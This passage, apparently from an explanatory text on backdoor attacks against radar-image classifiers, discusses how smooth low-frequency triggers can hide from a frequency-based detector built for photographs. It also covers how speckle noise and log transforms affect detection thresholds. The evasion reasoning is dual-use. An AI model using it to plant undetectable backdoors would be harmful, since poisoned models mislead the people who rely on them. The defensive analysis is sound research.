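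Smooth triggers can also hide in the low frequencies of a radar image, where the broad contrasts between water, fields and buildings hold much of the image's energy and a faint, slowly varying trigger adds only a little. Speckle fills the high frequencies, where the detector that Zeng, Park and colleagues built for photographs is designed to find disturbances. A detector trained on photographs would probably flag every radar image, and one retrained on radar images would have to distinguish the trigger's high frequencies from those of the speckle.

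The same model suggests a remedy for the uneven noise. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log I = \log R + \log n$$

The noise now has the same spread everywhere, so a defender can use one threshold for the whole image. The trigger doesn't become easier to see in bright areas, where it raises the logarithm by only 0.05, compared with 0.41 in the dark area. Standard speckle filters, which average neighbouring pixels, could weaken a trigger made of fine detail but would leave a smooth one almost intact. The right threshold also depends on the number of looks, so even two radar datasets may need separate calibration.
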